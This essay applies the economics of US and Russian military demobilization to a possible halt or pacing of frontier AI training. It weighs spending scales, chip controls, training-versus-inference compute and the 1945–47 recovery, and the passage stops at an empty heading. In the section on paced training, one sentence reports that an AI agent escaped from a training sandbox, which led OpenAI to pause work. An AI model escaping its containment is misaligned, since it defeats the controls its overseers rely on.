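# Lessons from military demobilization for unwinding a frontier AI investment boom

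## What is being compared, and how large were the cuts?

Military demobilization is the rapid reduction of armed forces and military spending after a war or a long military build-up. The United States demobilized five times in the twentieth century, after the two world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the Cold War, and Russia did so after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Each time, the government stopped buying much of what industries, regions and professions had grown up to supply. Governments seldom cut spending both deeply and quickly, so these episodes provide much of the evidence on how such cuts affect an economy.

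A coordinated halt on the most advanced AI work would be a cut of this sort. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on datacenters, partly to train stronger models. If they agreed to stop training them, or governments made them stop, some of that spending would lose its purpose, along with some of the loans, power contracts and jobs tied to it.

The prospect became less remote on September 12, 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace of development over nine hours. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing for it, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each agreed in public. These endorsements are a long way from a halt. Berkowitz left open whether the four meant the same thing by "slow", and Amodei wrote that democracies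 could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's. But an economic question that had been mostly hypothetical now has some practical interest, whichever design a government or the labs might choose.

### The terms

Historians of demobilization distinguish reconversion from conversion. Reconversion is the return of factories and workers to the civilian production they did before a war, as when a car plant makes tanks for three years and then makes cars again. Conversion means moving firms, plants or workers that specialized in military work into civilian work that is new to them. A missile maker that tries to build buses is an example. Reconversion is much easier because the tools, customers and know-how already exist. A datacenter built to train AI models has no earlier use to return to, so repurposing it would be conversion.

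On the AI side, capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Frontier training is the computation, including research experiments, that labs use to build models more capable than existing ones. Inference is running a finished model to serve its users. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) explains in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a training run is one enormous batch of work that tolerates delay, so a company can put it wherever power is cheap and plentiful, while inference often has to respond in real time and so sits closer to cities.

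Van Nieuwerburgh also puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI training campus at about $8.2 billion. Such a campus uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs $2.2 billion, the power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. The equipment is mostly servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the training.

### Five American cuts and a Russian one

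The table shows military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) at its peak and at the low point that followed. The figures from 1944 onward come from the White House's historical budget tables (2020), which list national defense outlays by fiscal year. The 1919 figure comes from *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Daggett 2010), a Congressional Research Service study. The last column compares dollars spent in the peak and low years, unadjusted for inflation.

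| Episode | Peak, % of GDP | Low point, % of GDP | Length of decline | Change in dollar outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States after 1918 | 14.1 (1919) | annual series starts in 1940 | – | – |
| United States after 1945 | 37.0 (1944) | 3.5 (1948) | 4 years | −88% |
| United States after 1953 | 13.8 (1953) | 9.7 (1956) | 3 years | −19% |
| United States after 1968 | 9.1 (1968) | 4.5 (1979) | 11 years | +42% |
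| United States after 1989 | 6.0 (1986) | 2.9 (1999) | 13 years | +0.5% |
| Russia after 1991 | no reliable figure | – | – | – |

The cut after the Second World War was by far the largest, and it was even faster than the table suggests. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1945, when defense spending was 36.6 percent of GDP, ended six weeks before Japan's surrender. By fiscal 1947, defense spending had fallen to 5.4 percent.

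The last column matters for the comparison with AI because an abrupt halt on AI training would cut dollars outright. After 1968 the defense share halved while the defense budget rose by 42 percent in dollars. The share shrank because of growth and inflation in the rest of the economy. Growth also explains part of the decline after the Cold War. Outlays fell from $304 billion in 1989 to $266 billion in 1996, but the *Introduction to the Historical Tables* attributes the low share of 1999 to above-average economic growth as well as to the end of the Cold War. The share had already been slipping for three years by 1989, when the Berlin Wall came down. Adjusting for prices would turn the small rise in dollars after 1986 into a real cut, and a painful one for the firms involved. Still, a contractor whose orders stay flat for a decade while prices rise has more time to adjust than one whose orders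 are cancelled. An abrupt halt on AI training would therefore be closer in form to 1945 and 1953 than to the two slow declines that people now living are more likely to remember.

The 1918 row has a peak but no low point, though the scale of the fall is clear enough. Daggett calculates the cost of World War I as the increase over average Army and Navy spending in the three years before it, and gets 13.6 percent of GDP in 1919. Prewar forces therefore cost the equivalent of about half a percent of 1919 GDP. By 1930 the entire federal budget, including defense, was 3.4 percent of GDP. Daggett warns against placing wars so far apart on one continuous scale, so the row is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

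The difficulty is worse for Russia. The Soviet government's published defense budget left out much of its military spending, so there is no agreed peak to measure from. The country also changed its borders, prices and system of ownership at about the same time as it cut its army, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the military cut from those of the other changes. The Russian case is a poor guide to national totals, but it is useful for studying what happened inside particular plants and towns.

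Other sources give larger figures for the 1945 episode. Total federal outlays, including interest and civilian programs, peaked at 42.7 percent of GDP in 1944. *The U.S. Postwar Miracle* (Henderson 2010) reports a fall in spending from 44 percent to 8.9 percent of national product, but this covers all federal purchases. Smaller discrepancies come from later revisions of GDP. For example, an older edition of the same official *Historical Tables* puts the 1944 defense share at 37.8 percent.

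The national unemployment rate shows little about the effect of the slow declines, because recessions, oil prices and interest rates also moved it over those eleven or thirteen years. The link between military cuts and unemployment is much closer after 1945. Henderson reports that the armed forces shrank from 12.0 million people to 2.7 million between August 1945 and July 1946. Over the same months, civilian employment rose from 53.6 million to 57.8 million, and the number of unemployed rose from 0.8 million to 2.3 million, a rate of 3.8 percent. The annual rate peaked at 3.9 percent in 1946.

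The combined number of soldiers, civilian workers and unemployed people fell by 3.6 million in eleven months. The forces shrank by some 9.3 million people, but civilian jobs grew by only 4.2 million. The unemployment rate stayed low partly because it does not count the millions of people who left the labor force. Economists have long disputed why the rest found jobs so fast.

### The AI buildout beside them

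Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the United States spends about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year, on datacenters and the computers and communications equipment in them. That is close to US defense spending, which the Congressional Budget Office projects at 2.8 percent of GDP in 2026, according to the Peterson Foundation's *The United States spends more on defense than the next 6 countries*.

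If the whole $840 billion disappeared within a year, the drop would equal 2.5 points of GDP. The fall in defense spending after 1944, as the Second World War ended, was thirteen times as large relative to the economy. But the drop would still be steeper than any one-year fall in the defense share of GDP since fiscal 1947. The largest since then was 2.2 points, between fiscal 1954 and 1955, as the Korean War budget came down.

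Not all of this spending would vanish, because companies would keep running the models they already have, and they bought servers long before the current boom. Furman estimates that spending above its 2015–2022 trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Losing only that excess in a year would be about as sharp as the first year of the decline after Korea, when the defense share of GDP fell by 1.1 points. A reasonable first guess, before allowing for imports or share prices, is that an abrupt halt would be a shock on the scale of 1953 to 1955 and far smaller than the one in 1945.

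A demobilization is one kind of precedent. The great private and public building booms are another, and here AI looks larger. Van Nieuwerburgh compares average annual investment as a share of American GDP:

- railroads, 1865 to 1890: 2.4 percent
- interstate highways, 1956 to 1973: 1.6 percent
- electrification, 1905 to 1925: 1.1 percent
- telecom and fiber, 1996 to 2003: 0.8 percent
- AI datacenters, projected for 2025 to 2032: 2.8 percent

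The AI figure warrants some caution because it is a forecast, while the four figures it is compared with are historical. Van Nieuwerburgh starts from announced and planned projects, which could add as much as 200 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. The country has about 50 gigawatts now and another 36 under construction. At $8.2 billion for each 200 megawatts, the additions would cost $8.2 trillion, or an average of 2.8 percent of GDP over eight years, allowing for economic growth. If developers shelve half of the announced projects, the average falls to about 1.4 percent, below the figure for the highways. The current rate of spending is more certain, and Furman finds that it has already passed that of the telecom boom. The forecast still matters because companies and lenders have based plans on it, and a halt would disrupt those plans as well as the construction now under way.

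### Four differences

Size is the easier part of the comparison. The AI buildout also differs from a war economy in who pays, what people would buy instead, where the goods come from and what investors have staked on it. Not all of these differences make a halt harder to absorb.

In every demobilization the buyer was a government. It chose the timing, it could compensate the suppliers whose contracts it cancelled, and it could raise other spending as it cut. Federal outlays on veterans rose from $110 million in fiscal 1945 to $6.3 billion in fiscal 1947, half the size of that year's defense budget. The government also didn't need its bombers to earn a return in order to pay its debts. Private companies are buying the datacenters, and they expect revenue from them. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the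 largest cloud companies' new computing needs require between 2025 and 2028. A government that ordered a halt would be cutting private spending and would have to decide whether to compensate the companies and their investors.

Households in 1945 had also been waiting to spend. The government had banned the production of cars, refrigerators, sewing machines and bicycles during the war, and Henderson notes that the whole American car industry sold 139 cars in 1943, all from existing stock. Manufacturers therefore had ready customers when the bans ended. The AI boom has not kept households from buying goods in this way, but it may, to a lesser degree, have delayed some business investment. Furman finds that private investment excluding datacenters, computers and communications gear is now 16.1 percent of GDP, down from 16.8 percent in 2023–24, and spending on new factories, offices and warehouses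 has fallen by more than a tenth in a year. If high interest rates and a shortage of electricians are holding those projects back, some would revive once datacenters stopped competing for credit and workers, but they would not if the problem is weak demand.

American workers made most of what the American military bought. Military-related jobs in industry fell from 11.0 million to 0.8 million between 1945 and 1947, according to figures from the economic historian Robert Higgs that Henderson reproduces. The AI buildout relies heavily on imports. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the above-trend spending goes on imports, with close to 90 percent for computers and only about 10 percent for construction, and thinks the true share could be higher. If he is right about the 75 percent, about 1 percentage point of the extra 1.3 percent of GDP is spent on foreign equipment. A halt would therefore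 reduce American production by less than the total drop in spending, and much of the loss would fall on the countries that make the chips and servers.

Share prices, however, are more exposed to a halt in AI investment than they were to demobilization. The stock market did not depend on tank orders in 1945, and investors had long expected the war to end. By contrast, seven companies at the center of the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Furman. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. People who own shares tend to spend more when share prices rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. A halt could therefore affect households that have never worked in or near a datacenter on the day it was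 announced, before any construction crews stopped work.

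## What would a halt on frontier training stop, and what would keep running?

How much a halt would cut datacenter spending depends on what governments or labs stop. The comparison with 1953 to 1955 assumed that it would wipe out all of the recent growth, but some proposals would leave nearly every datacenter busy. Most proposals fit one of three cases, from mildest to strictest. In paced training, labs keep training but agree to limit how fast capabilities rise. In a training halt, training above a set limit stops everywhere while inference continues. A halt with chip controls adds monitoring of AI chips and limits on making or using them.

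### Paced training

Support inside the industry is mostly for pacing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not call for a slowdown.

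In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, proposing that each lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei was explicit that pacing does not mean halting model training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

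On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They favor measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model does about as well, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten possible next fragments of text.

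Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the score describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned from a mass of text, but before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code and solve science problems, among other things. He argues that the score misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a lab that reached the limit would move its chips to reinforcement learning, and its demand for chips might hardly fall.

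OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A lab that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-offering documents as ruling out pacing unless the whole industry takes part. Mowshowitz also puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic filed those documents six weeks after Amodei's first essay, so it apparently does not expect pacing to leave it with chips it cannot use.

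### A training halt, with and without chip controls

Berkowitz describes a stronger proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders, who is pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. This is close to a training halt. Companies could keep their chips and keep selling access to their existing models, but they could not train anything above the legal limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has drafted a detailed plan for a halt with chip controls. The plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. Governments would monitor training runs that use more than 10²² FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and ban those above 10²⁴. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest of its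 Llama 3 models in 2024, so the ban would rule out runs far smaller than some that labs have already completed.

Chip controls are meant to make the limits enforceable. Owners would move their AI chips into a smaller number of declared datacenters, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. An unmonitored site could hold at most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a cluster that MIRI estimates cost about $500,000 in 2025. Cheating with a cluster that size would be slow. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the banned level.

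MIRI would also restrict some AI research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) helps to explain why. It estimates how much computing went into developing each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. A training halt without research restrictions would therefore let much research continue below the limit, and the researchers would stay employed and their chips in use.

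Existing AI products would survive either kind of halt, and MIRI says it wants to preserve access to them. The chip rules would probably be hardest on universities and startups with a few dozen chips, which would have to move them or give them up. A large company could keep its chips in place, because its campus could become a declared datacenter, but it would have trouble expanding. Governments would track new chip production, and MIRI thinks the halt might have to last for decades, so the company could not count on buying whatever chips it wanted for inference.

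### Stopping construction instead

Sanders has also urged a moratorium on building new datacenters, and some communities voted on local bans in November 2026. A construction moratorium and a training halt could each happen without the other. Under a moratorium, labs could keep training stronger models in their existing datacenters and replace old chips with better ones. The moratorium's effect would depend heavily on whether it covered the 36 gigawatts of capacity that builders have already started. Under a training halt, developers could still build as many datacenters as they liked for inference.

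A moratorium might well do more immediate damage to American production. Buildings and power infrastructure are less than a third of the cost of a training campus, but most of that money stays in the country, while most of the computers are imported. A company would also have to find room elsewhere for its new servers. A local ban, though, may only move the whole project to another county.

### How much computing goes to training?

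Labs divide their computing between inference and frontier training, which includes research experiments as well as the final runs that produce a new model. One of the few recent estimates of this split is for Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, used press reports of the company's projections for 2025 to estimate that it spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, which puts frontier training at about 60 percent of the total. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from reports that Anthropic kept 40 percent of its $4.5 billion in revenue after the cost of serving customers, and assumed the other 60 percent went to inference.

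Those proportions are already out of date. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, 2026). Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, though Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss.

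These numbers only narrow down the new split between inference and training. If inference still cost 60 cents for each dollar of revenue, it would have come to $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the whole computing bill, so its cost must have fallen relative to revenue. At 40 cents, frontier training would have taken about a third of the bill, and at 20 cents, two-thirds.

Final training runs are the smaller part of what labs spend on research and training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* extends an earlier estimate for OpenAI to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If Anthropic's 2025 budget followed the same pattern, its final runs took less than 30 percent of its computing. A limit on the size of a single run would therefore stop the final runs but miss many of the experiments. Some experiments would lose their purpose, since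 labs do them to prepare for the next large run. Safety research could continue, but it would use few chips. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6 percent of its AI research computing in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores the attempts, so much of the training consists of running the model. Labs use their own products heavily as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. A halt would stop some of that inference along with the research it supports.

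Frontier training uses a much smaller share of the world's AI chips than of any one lab's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If all five devoted 60 percent of their computing to frontier training, as Anthropic did that year, the worldwide share would be under 30 percent. The share has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the rest of the world.

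### How fast would inference have to grow?

Suppose a share *t* of all AI computing goes to frontier training, and a halt frees every chip involved. Inference and other permitted uses start with the remaining 1 − *t*. If nobody installs more chips, these uses must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *t*) to keep every chip in use. If *t* is one half, they must double. Doing so over two years requires growth by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2) each year.

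This assumes that chip deliveries stop, but they would not stop immediately. Jason Li (2026) finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. If capacity kept growing at that rate after a halt, inference would have to fill the new chips as well as the freed ones, and the required annual growth factor would be 2.6 times as high.

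| Share of computing in training (*t*) | No new chips, gap filled in 1 year | No new chips, 2 years (per year) | Capacity grows 2.6× a year, gap filled in 1 year | Capacity grows 2.6× a year, 2 years (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2× | 1.1× | 3.1× | 2.8× |
| 30% | 1.4× | 1.2× | 3.7× | 3.1× |
| 50% | 2.0× | 1.4× | 5.2× | 3.7× |
| 60% | 2.5× | 1.6× | 6.5× | 4.1× |

The chips freed by a halt would be easier to absorb than continued deliveries. If the freed share, *t*, is 30 percent and inference doubles every year, inference would absorb the freed chips in about six months with no new deliveries. If deliveries continued at the current pace, inference would never catch up with supply.

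Demand has been growing fast enough to make even the right-hand columns conceivable. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That 3.5-fold rise is close to what the 30 percent row requires in a full year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 analysis in which demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so some customers were probably waiting for chips.

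There are good reasons not to extrapolate from this. Revenue can grow faster than computing, as it evidently did at Anthropic when inference became cheaper relative to sales. Chips have also become better at inference. Li's 4.6-fold figure measures growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. That capacity grew far more than raw computing did, so customers would need to demand more work than the table suggests to fill the same chips. With *t* at 30 percent and agent capacity growing 4.6-fold, demand for agents' work would have to rise 6.6-fold in a year.

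A halt would also change demand for AI. Much of the recent growth came from new models that could do things the old ones could not, and a halt would cut off their supply. Cheaper computing would increase demand, as would wider use by the many businesses that have barely begun to use the current models. Nobody has seen AI revenue grow for long without better models arriving, so any estimate of the net effect is a guess.

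That guess matters a lot for investment. At current rates, the world would add 1.6 times its existing AI capacity over the next year. Suppose again that training uses 30 percent of capacity and a halt ends it. If inference then tripled in a year, the world would need 2.1 times today's capacity, and companies could cut their planned additions by about 31 percent. If inference only doubled, the world would need 1.4 times today's capacity, and companies could cut additions by 75 percent.

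The United States spends $840 billion a year on datacenters and their equipment, so those cuts would come to between $260 billion and $630 billion, or 0.8 to 1.9 percent of GDP. This estimate is rough because it assumes American spending follows world capacity, includes ordinary datacenters that have little to do with AI, and ignores the replacement of worn-out chips. Still, the range includes the above-trend spending of 1.3 percent of GDP used in the comparison with Korea.

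### Which spending would go first?

The table sorts spending by how soon each policy would affect it, on the assumption that companies order less when demand falls and that governments do not pay for idle capacity.

| Policy | Stops at once | Shrinks or waits | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paced training | Individual runs that reach a limit | The next, larger training runs | Inference, most experiments, safety testing, most construction |
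| Training halt | Runs above the limit, and the electricity they use | New chip orders and datacenters, until inference catches up | Inference, research below the limit, payments under existing contracts |
| Halt with chip controls | Runs above the limit, restricted research, large chip purchases for undeclared sites | New chips for inference, until monitors can track them | Inference in declared datacenters, payments under existing contracts |
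| Construction moratorium | New building projects | Equipment meant for those buildings | Training and inference in existing datacenters |

A halt with chip controls would also create some spending, because owners would have to move chips and governments would have to hire inspectors and equip datacenters for monitoring. This spending would be small compared with a lost year of chip orders, but it would begin just as other work was declining.

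In all of these cases, payments would fall more slowly than computing. A lab can end a training run in minutes, but it usually cannot hand back the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for five years, and that the initial lease at one of the datacenters for its buildout runs for ten years. Anthropic would owe rent on those chips whether it used them for training, used them to serve customers or left them switched off.

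## Why did the United States avoid a depression after 1945?

By the rough estimate above, an abrupt halt to AI investment might cut American spending by 0.8 to 1.9 percent of GDP in a year. The federal government cut its spending by many times that much in 1945 and 1946, yet the depression that many economists had forecast never came. The reasons ought to apply again if they were general, but the episode is much less reassuring if they were specific to 1945.

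### The forecasts

Paul Samuelson, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the best-known warning in 1943. He wrote that if the war ended within six months and the government rushed to demobilize, scrapped price controls and cut its deficit to the levels of the 1930s, the country would face "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" that any economy had known. Henderson notes that the government went further than Samuelson had feared by moving to a budget surplus.

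Official forecasters had two more years of data and were still pessimistic. Everett Hagen, a planner in the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, collected economists' projections in 1945 and made two of his own just after Japan's surrender. Both put unemployment at 8.1 million, about 15 percent of the civilian labor force, in the first quarter of 1946. In the more optimistic one, unemployment then fell to 5.6 million by mid-1947, while in the other it rose to 9.3 million.

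Hagen and Kirkpatrick (1947), in *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period*, explain the method. Hagen first added up the spending that he thought would not depend on the current level of output, such as government purchases, business investment and car sales. With a fixed allowance for everyday purchases, this came to $114.2 billion a year. He then assumed that households would spend another 29.4 cents on everyday goods and services for each dollar of gross national product (GNP, a close relative of GDP). Output, *Y*, therefore had to satisfy

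*Y* = 114.2 + 0.294*Y*

which gives 114.2 ÷ 0.706, or $161.8 billion. The same equation implies a multiplier, the change in total output caused by a one-dollar change in spending, of 1 ÷ 0.706, or about 1.4. Hagen divided output by an estimate of output per worker to get employment, and counted everyone left over in the labor force as unemployed. A moderate error in output could therefore produce an enormous error in unemployment.

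Sapir's 1949 post-mortem, *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*, puts actual unemployment in that quarter at 2.7 million, or 5 percent. Hagen's forecast was three times as high. The Cato Institute's history of the New Deal and the recovery puts the error at more than 5.5 million people. Sapir, who had helped to make a similar forecast, gives figures that show where the forecast of spending went wrong.

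| First quarter of 1946, $ billion at an annual rate | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | 49.0 | 39.6 | −9.4 |
| Private investment and net exports | 13.3 | 23.1 | +9.8 |
| Consumer spending | 99.5 | 121.0 | +21.5 |
| Total output | 161.8 | 183.7 | +21.9 |

The government cut spending faster than Hagen expected, which by his own method should have made the outcome worse. Higher investment and exports offset the faster cuts, and higher consumer spending accounts for almost all of the remaining forecast error. The actual figures include some inflation, which Hagen had assumed would not occur, but even after a rough correction for it, Sapir finds that the consumption forecast was 16 percent too low.

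Hagen had misjudged households in two ways. He underestimated their income, because Congress cut taxes more than he expected and wages, farm incomes and payments to discharged soldiers all rose. He also assumed that people who could not yet buy a car would keep saving the money, as they had during the war, but they spent it on food, clothing and other everyday goods. By early 1946 these purchases were 18 percent above the prewar pattern. Sapir calculates that correcting the first mistake alone would have raised the forecast of output by $10 billion, and correcting the second alone by about $8 billion.

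Federal purchases kept falling, reaching 8.9 percent of GNP in 1948, while federal revenue fell only from $44.4 billion in 1945 to $39.7 billion in 1947. The Money Illusion's *1946* notes that the budget swung from a deficit of more than 20 percent of GDP in fiscal 1945 to a surplus two years later. Even so, annual unemployment never rose above 3.9 percent.

### Did output fall?

Official figures show a severe depression after the war. Real (inflation-adjusted) GNP fell by about 12 percent in 1946, the worst one-year drop on record. *The Mystery of the Missing Depression* (Moser, 2026) gives a 20.6 percent fall in real GDP, but that number comes from an older version of the accounts.

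Higgs thinks the comparison is nearly meaningless, and Henderson and Moser agree. One reason is that wartime controls held official prices down while shops ran short, so the price index missed some inflation. When the controls lapsed in the summer of 1946, food prices rose 12.9 percent in a month. Statisticians recorded the jump as new inflation and lowered their estimates of real output accordingly, although much of the increase had built up during the war. The other reason is that the government was buying about 40 percent of everything the country produced during the war. National accounts value a bomber at what the government paid for it, even though no ordinary buyer had to decide whether it was worth that price.

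These are good reasons not to read 1946 as a collapse in living standards. People could buy tires, meat and nylons again, and private output rose by 29.5 percent in the accounts that Higgs used. But industrial production did fall, by more than a third on the Federal Reserve's index, as Moser notes. Factories had stopped making huge quantities of weapons that were no longer needed, and the puzzle is why so few of the people who had made or used them became unemployed.

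This argument would be weaker after an AI halt. Private companies buy servers and datacenters at market prices, so economists could not easily dismiss a fall in measured output as a result of how output is counted.

### What replaced the war spending?

The textbook answer is that consumers increased their spending when the war ended, because they had gone without cars and refrigerators for years and had saved a great deal of money. The next table shows how each kind of spending changed over two periods. The first column of changes uses Sapir's figures, and the second uses Commerce Department data reproduced in Econlib (2010). Neither set of figures is adjusted for inflation.

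| Change in annual spending, $ billion | First half of 1945 to first quarter of 1946 | 1945 to 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | −58.6 | −56.7 |
| Consumer spending | +17.6 | +42.0 |
| Private investment and net exports | +18.0 | +35.8 |
| Total output | −22.9 | +21.1 |

By 1947 private spending had risen by more than government purchases had fallen, and consumers accounted for over half of the increase. In early 1946, consumer spending had made up for only 30 percent of the fall in government purchases, and investment and exports had made up for about another 30 percent.

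Moser's main objection to the textbook answer is timing. By his figures, consumer spending rose by only about $14 billion between 1945 and 1946, which offset at most a fifth of the government's cuts, and the surge did not come until late 1946 and 1947. Sapir's quarterly data show somewhat stronger consumer spending, but they support the basic point, because unemployment was already low when two-fifths of the lost spending had yet to return.

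Households kept adding to their savings after the war, but much more slowly. They saved 25.5 percent of their disposable income in 1944, 9.5 percent in 1946 and 4.3 percent in 1947. These rates are the better evidence against the popular account that families ran down their wartime savings. Moser disputes that account by pointing out that families' liquid savings grew from $151.1 billion in November 1945 to $168.5 billion at the end of 1947. This is weaker evidence because when one family spends its bank deposit, the money moves to someone else's account, so total deposits need not fall however much people spend.

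Sapir found that a return to normal saving rates could explain consumer spending in early 1946, without an additional spending surge. The prewar relation between income and spending predicts consumption of $118.6 billion for that period, close to the actual $121.0 billion. Sapir also suspected that owning war bonds may have made families feel able to save less of their pay, but he complained that the main survey of the time had not asked about it.

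Business investment was just as important relative to where it started, rising from $10.8 billion in 1945 to $35.0 billion in 1947. Before Germany surrendered, manufacturers told the Commerce Department that they planned to spend $4.5 billion on plant and equipment in the following year, two and a half times their annual average for 1929 to 1940. They planned this even though, as Hagen and Kirkpatrick note, the sales they expected were consistent with a GNP a quarter below its 1944 level. They needed the equipment because, according to the Cato Institute's account, American business had worn out its buildings and machines faster than it replaced them for most of the 1930s and again during the war.

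Foreign buyers also helped. *Net Exports and the Avoidance of High Unemployment During Reconversion, 1945–1947* (2011) traces the export surplus through the industries that filled the orders and finds that it supported 1.33 million jobs in 1946 and 1.97 million in 1947, close to half of the growth in private employment in those years. This method cannot show how many of those workers would otherwise have been making goods for Americans, who were short of nearly everything. Hagen had also expected government loans to pay for the surplus, so it was not a purely private replacement for public spending.

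### The people who stopped working

Unemployment stayed low in the first winter of peace mostly because people left the labor force. Sapir's seasonally adjusted figures show the armed forces shrinking by 7.0 million between the first half of 1945 and the first quarter of 1946. Civilian employment fell by about 2 million in the autumn, then recovered to 51.3 million, slightly below where it began. Unemployment rose by 1.9 million, and the remaining 5.4 million people were no longer working or looking for work.

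Some were veterans taking a break. Hagen and Kirkpatrick estimate that this alone kept between 1.5 and 2 million people out of the civilian labor force, and they concede that the forecast had overlooked this possibility. Fewer were in college than people often suppose. About 800,000 veterans were enrolled in September 1946, and Henderson reports that the unemployment rate would have been only 1.4 points higher if all of them had been unsuccessfully looking for work.

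Makers of cars, appliances and other durable goods also kept workers on while they refitted their plants. Hagen and Kirkpatrick estimate that the forecast missed nearly a million jobs in the last quarter of 1945 because it overlooked this. They presume that the tax code was part of the reason companies kept these workers. Until the end of 1945, companies that owed excess-profits tax could deduct wages at such a high rate that an extra dollar of pay cost them only 14.5 cents.

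The largest dispute is over how to count the women who left work after the war. By Henderson's count, about 4.9 million women joined the labor force between 1941 and 1944, and roughly half as many had left by 1947. *The Role of World War II in the Rise of Women's Work*, which draws on surveys from 1944 and 1951, likewise finds that almost half of the women who started work during the war had stopped before 1950. Many did not choose to stop. Returning servicemen had a legal right to their old jobs, the government's employment offices gave veterans priority, and most unions dropped their female members. The economics writer Frances Coppola calls low postwar unemployment a statistical fudge because women who gave up looking for work did not count as unemployed.

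An appendix to the Cato Institute history disputes this with two surveys. In the spring of 1945, a quarter of the women in war industries told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they planned to stop working when the war ended. When the bureau surveyed 3,600 of its respondents again that winter, 29 percent had stopped. Scaled up to the whole workforce, the planned departures come to just under 2 million, compared with an actual fall of 2.2 million in women's employment outside farming by February 1946.

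The match is impressive but doesn't settle the question. Some women may have planned to leave because they already knew that nobody would keep them on, though this is unlikely according to the appendix. An upper limit on hidden unemployment is more useful. The female labor force shrank by 3.25 million between April 1945 and 1947. If all of those women had wanted jobs and been counted as unemployed in July 1946, the unemployment rate would have been just under 9 percent instead of 3.8. Coppola would then be right that the official rate hid at least half the problem, but Hagen's forecast of 15 percent would still have been far too high.

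### Controls and confidence

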